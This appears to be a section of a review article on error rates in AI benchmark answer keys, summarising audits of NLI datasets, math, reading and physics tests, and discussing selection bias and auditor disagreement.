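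Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of language models label 160 randomly sampled items from each of four datasets. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

| Dataset | Type of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers found wrong |
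|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In BEGIN, for example, one source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The source clearly supports the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016", but the original label marked it as unsupported.

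Across the four datasets, the original label was wrong in 84 of the 182 disputes, or 46%. The models were wrong slightly more often than the labels, so automatically replacing the disputed labels would have added more errors than it removed. Disputed labels were more likely to be wrong when the models were more confident, and more than two thirds were wrong when confidence exceeded 95%.

The sample is random, but the researchers assumed that every undisputed label was correct, so they would have missed any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators. Sampling error also matters with only 160 items per dataset, and the researchers estimated minimum error rates for the full datasets ranging from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN. These rates are lower than the 17% to 28% suggested by agreement in the Anthropic data, which makes sense because it is usually easier to judge whether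 a source supports a statement than which of two replies is better.

### Fifteen tests that models had almost mastered

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, wanted tests on which a perfect score would be possible. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several language models and read every question that at least one model missed. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or missing information, and corrected the answer key where a sound question had a wrong answer.

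| Type of test | Questions | Bad questions removed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple arithmetic tests | 442 | 21 (4.8%) | 3 |
| GSM8K and SVAMP (school word problems) | 600 | 53 (8.8%) | 4 |
| High school mathematics from MMLU | 270 | 2 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Three logic tests | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Checking claims against tables | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 3 |
| Three reading tests | 750 | 193 (25.7%) | 16 |
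| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Questions about photographs | 600 | 352 (58.7%) | Not reported |

(The paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but its own counts imply about 9%.)

With the photographs excluded, bad questions outnumbered wrong answers 310 to 26. One SVAMP question states that you have 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags you have, but the stored answer was 2 instead of 14. A more typical problem is a GSM8K question that begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls", so no answer fits everything it says.

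The reading tests did badly partly because open questions allow many correct phrasings, and no key can list them all. In SQuAD2.0, workers also had to write questions whose answers were not in the passage. One worker apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

These rates depend on a strict standard. A person marking homework would accept many of the answers that made Vendrow and colleagues reject a question as ambiguous. They had good reason to be strict, since they wanted every remaining failure to be the model's fault.

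### Questions that experts wrote

Audits have found much higher error rates in newer tests, which use difficult questions written by experts. Most of the detailed evidence comes from physics.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, auditors reviewed 152 answers that the original graders had marked wrong, and blamed the benchmark or its grader in 148 cases. The answers came from three tests, with 300 questions in total, that were built from existing exercises and exams rather than written by experts. Most of the 148 cases were errors by the grading software, which had rejected correct answers to 91 questions, or about 30% of the total. The other 57 were errors in the benchmark itself, so at least 19% of the questions were flawed.

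| Test | How the auditors chose questions | Questions checked | Benchmark errors | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Failures among 100 | 56 | 13 | At least 13% |
| PRISM-Physics | Failures among 100 | 74 | 26 | At least 26% |
| UGPhysics | Failures among 100 | 22 | 18 | At least 18% |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | Failures among 202 | 98 | 86 | At least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 56 | 21 | About 38% |
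| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Experts wrote the questions for the last three benchmarks. The 60% for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, comes from checking every question, but the test is small and each question had only one reviewer. The auditors repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions, which suggests that most needed a correction or an added assumption rather than a new problem.

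GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Part of that rise comes from how the auditors chose which questions to remove. They removed 86 questions that the model had failed in an earlier run and kept every question it had passed. If the model had also failed all 86 in the scored run, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% even if all of them were sound. The new score depends on the auditors' decisions about what to remove, and flawed questions that the model passed are still in the test.

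Ansari and colleagues cite two other reviews of Humanity's Last Exam. A 2025 review by the research organization FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a revision from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that models' scores rose substantially after experts corrected the test. The 30% is not directly comparable with the 43% in physics, because the physics figure includes unclear questions.

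Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The share of stored answers that were wrong may be lower, because a revision can also clarify a question whose answer was right.

On about a quarter of the questions in the science test GPQA, an expert disagreed with the key and did not later recognize having made a mistake. This gives a rough upper limit on the share of wrong answers in the key. Some of these disagreements will be due to errors in the key, but many are probably due to mistakes the experts never noticed. GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions that both experts got right, should have fewer errors.

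### Do harder questions have more errors?

Apart from questions about photographs, the expert-written tests have the highest error rates, but difficulty alone doesn't explain this. In Vendrow and colleagues' audit, high school mathematics was the hardest of the six mathematics tests and had the lowest error rate, while some of the easiest arithmetic had more errors. About a quarter of the reading questions were bad, though most adults find such questions easy. Error rates seem to depend at least as much on how precisely a question defines its answer as on how hard it is.

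Auditors also check harder tests more thoroughly, and a second check often finds errors that the first one missed. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had already passed a review by three experts. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) audited a test in which a model must pick the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Other researchers had already corrected that test once. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 of its 4,917 items, changed 211 labels and removed another 56 items. By their standards, at least 5.4% of the corrected test was therefore still wrong or unanswerable.

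But more thorough searching probably can't explain the whole difference. Ansari and colleagues used the same three categories on UGPhysics, a test of undergraduate physics, and on Humanity's Last Exam, and in both they checked only the questions that the model failed. They found errors in at least 18% of the UGPhysics questions and at least 43% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests could be equally flawed only if about a third of the 78 UGPhysics questions that the model passed were also flawed, which seems unlikely because its answers to those questions matched the key.

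The way builders select hard questions may partly explain the errors in answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong key. Current models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong key. If the builders keep only the questions that models fail, 190 sound questions and all 50 wrong ones remain, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Humanity's Last Exam screened submissions against language models in this way and then had people review them. Because this screening tends to keep questions with wrong keys, the human review has to remove most of them.

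Expert-written questions are useful because they are difficult, but this also makes them hard to check. Only a few people can check a calculation in condensed matter theory, and it may take them hours. An expert writing a question may also leave out a convention that everyone in their field takes for granted.

### Who checked the auditors?

People who audit answer keys also often disagree with each other. Gema and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 on whether a virology question had any error. With 57% of the questions flawed, this means that two auditors disagreed on about 16% of all the virology questions. In formal logic, where a proof can settle the matter, their kappa was 1.0.

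In the physics audit, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures on the four tests where only failures were checked, and they chose different categories for 56 of them, or 29%. Kappa is about 0.46, almost the same as for InstructGPT's raters, if chance agreement is estimated from the final share of each category. But 34 of the 56 disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only the other 22, or 11% of the 196. The finding that most failures were not the model's fault is therefore more reliable than the split between benchmark and grader errors.

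That agreement may be inflated, because every reviewer of these failures saw a preliminary review written by an AI system. If that review supported the model's answer, both reviewers may have followed it. Reviewers for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark could also use AI tools, but the researchers asked them to outline their own approach before reading the stored solution.

The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 CritPt challenges. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of these and measured a score of 82.6% before repairing any questions. Even if all the correct answers in Artificial Analysis's test came from those 56, the model's score on them would be about 40%. The official solutions are secret, so the auditors had worked out their own. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation.

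Several factors could have contributed. The official solutions or grader may be wrong, the model may have had better tools in the new test, or auditors who used AI tools may have made the same mistakes as the model. A separate audit by Anthropic offers some support for the claim that the test is flawed. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and its own model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. But that audit did not compare the two sets of solutions, so it can't show which set is right.

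Philippov and colleagues describe a bias that affects any audit in which models choose the items. The three lexicographers who reviewed the key could change a label only if language models had disputed it, so corrections can only move the key toward models' views. The lexicographers did not see which meaning came from the key or from a model, but the screen highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or programs had considered plausible. They agreed only moderately on these difficult items (kappa 0.537), and all three chose the same meaning for 124 of the 363.

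For example, a sentence in the test begins "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The original label for "study" was the activity of investigating, and the lexicographers changed it to the written report because the next sentence mentions a report. The new label is better, but the old one was not a serious mistake. Counting it as the same kind of error as an answer of −√2 for a positive ratio makes the error rate harder to interpret.

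Some auditors, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, also have an interest in the outcome, because they develop models whose scores look better when the test is at fault. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and a test that requires an unstated function name is unfair whoever points it out. But for less obvious flaws, auditors should review a random sample of the questions models passed along with the ones they failed, without knowing which are which. This would show how often auditors find fault with questions that nobody had reason to suspect, and would give an error rate for the whole test.
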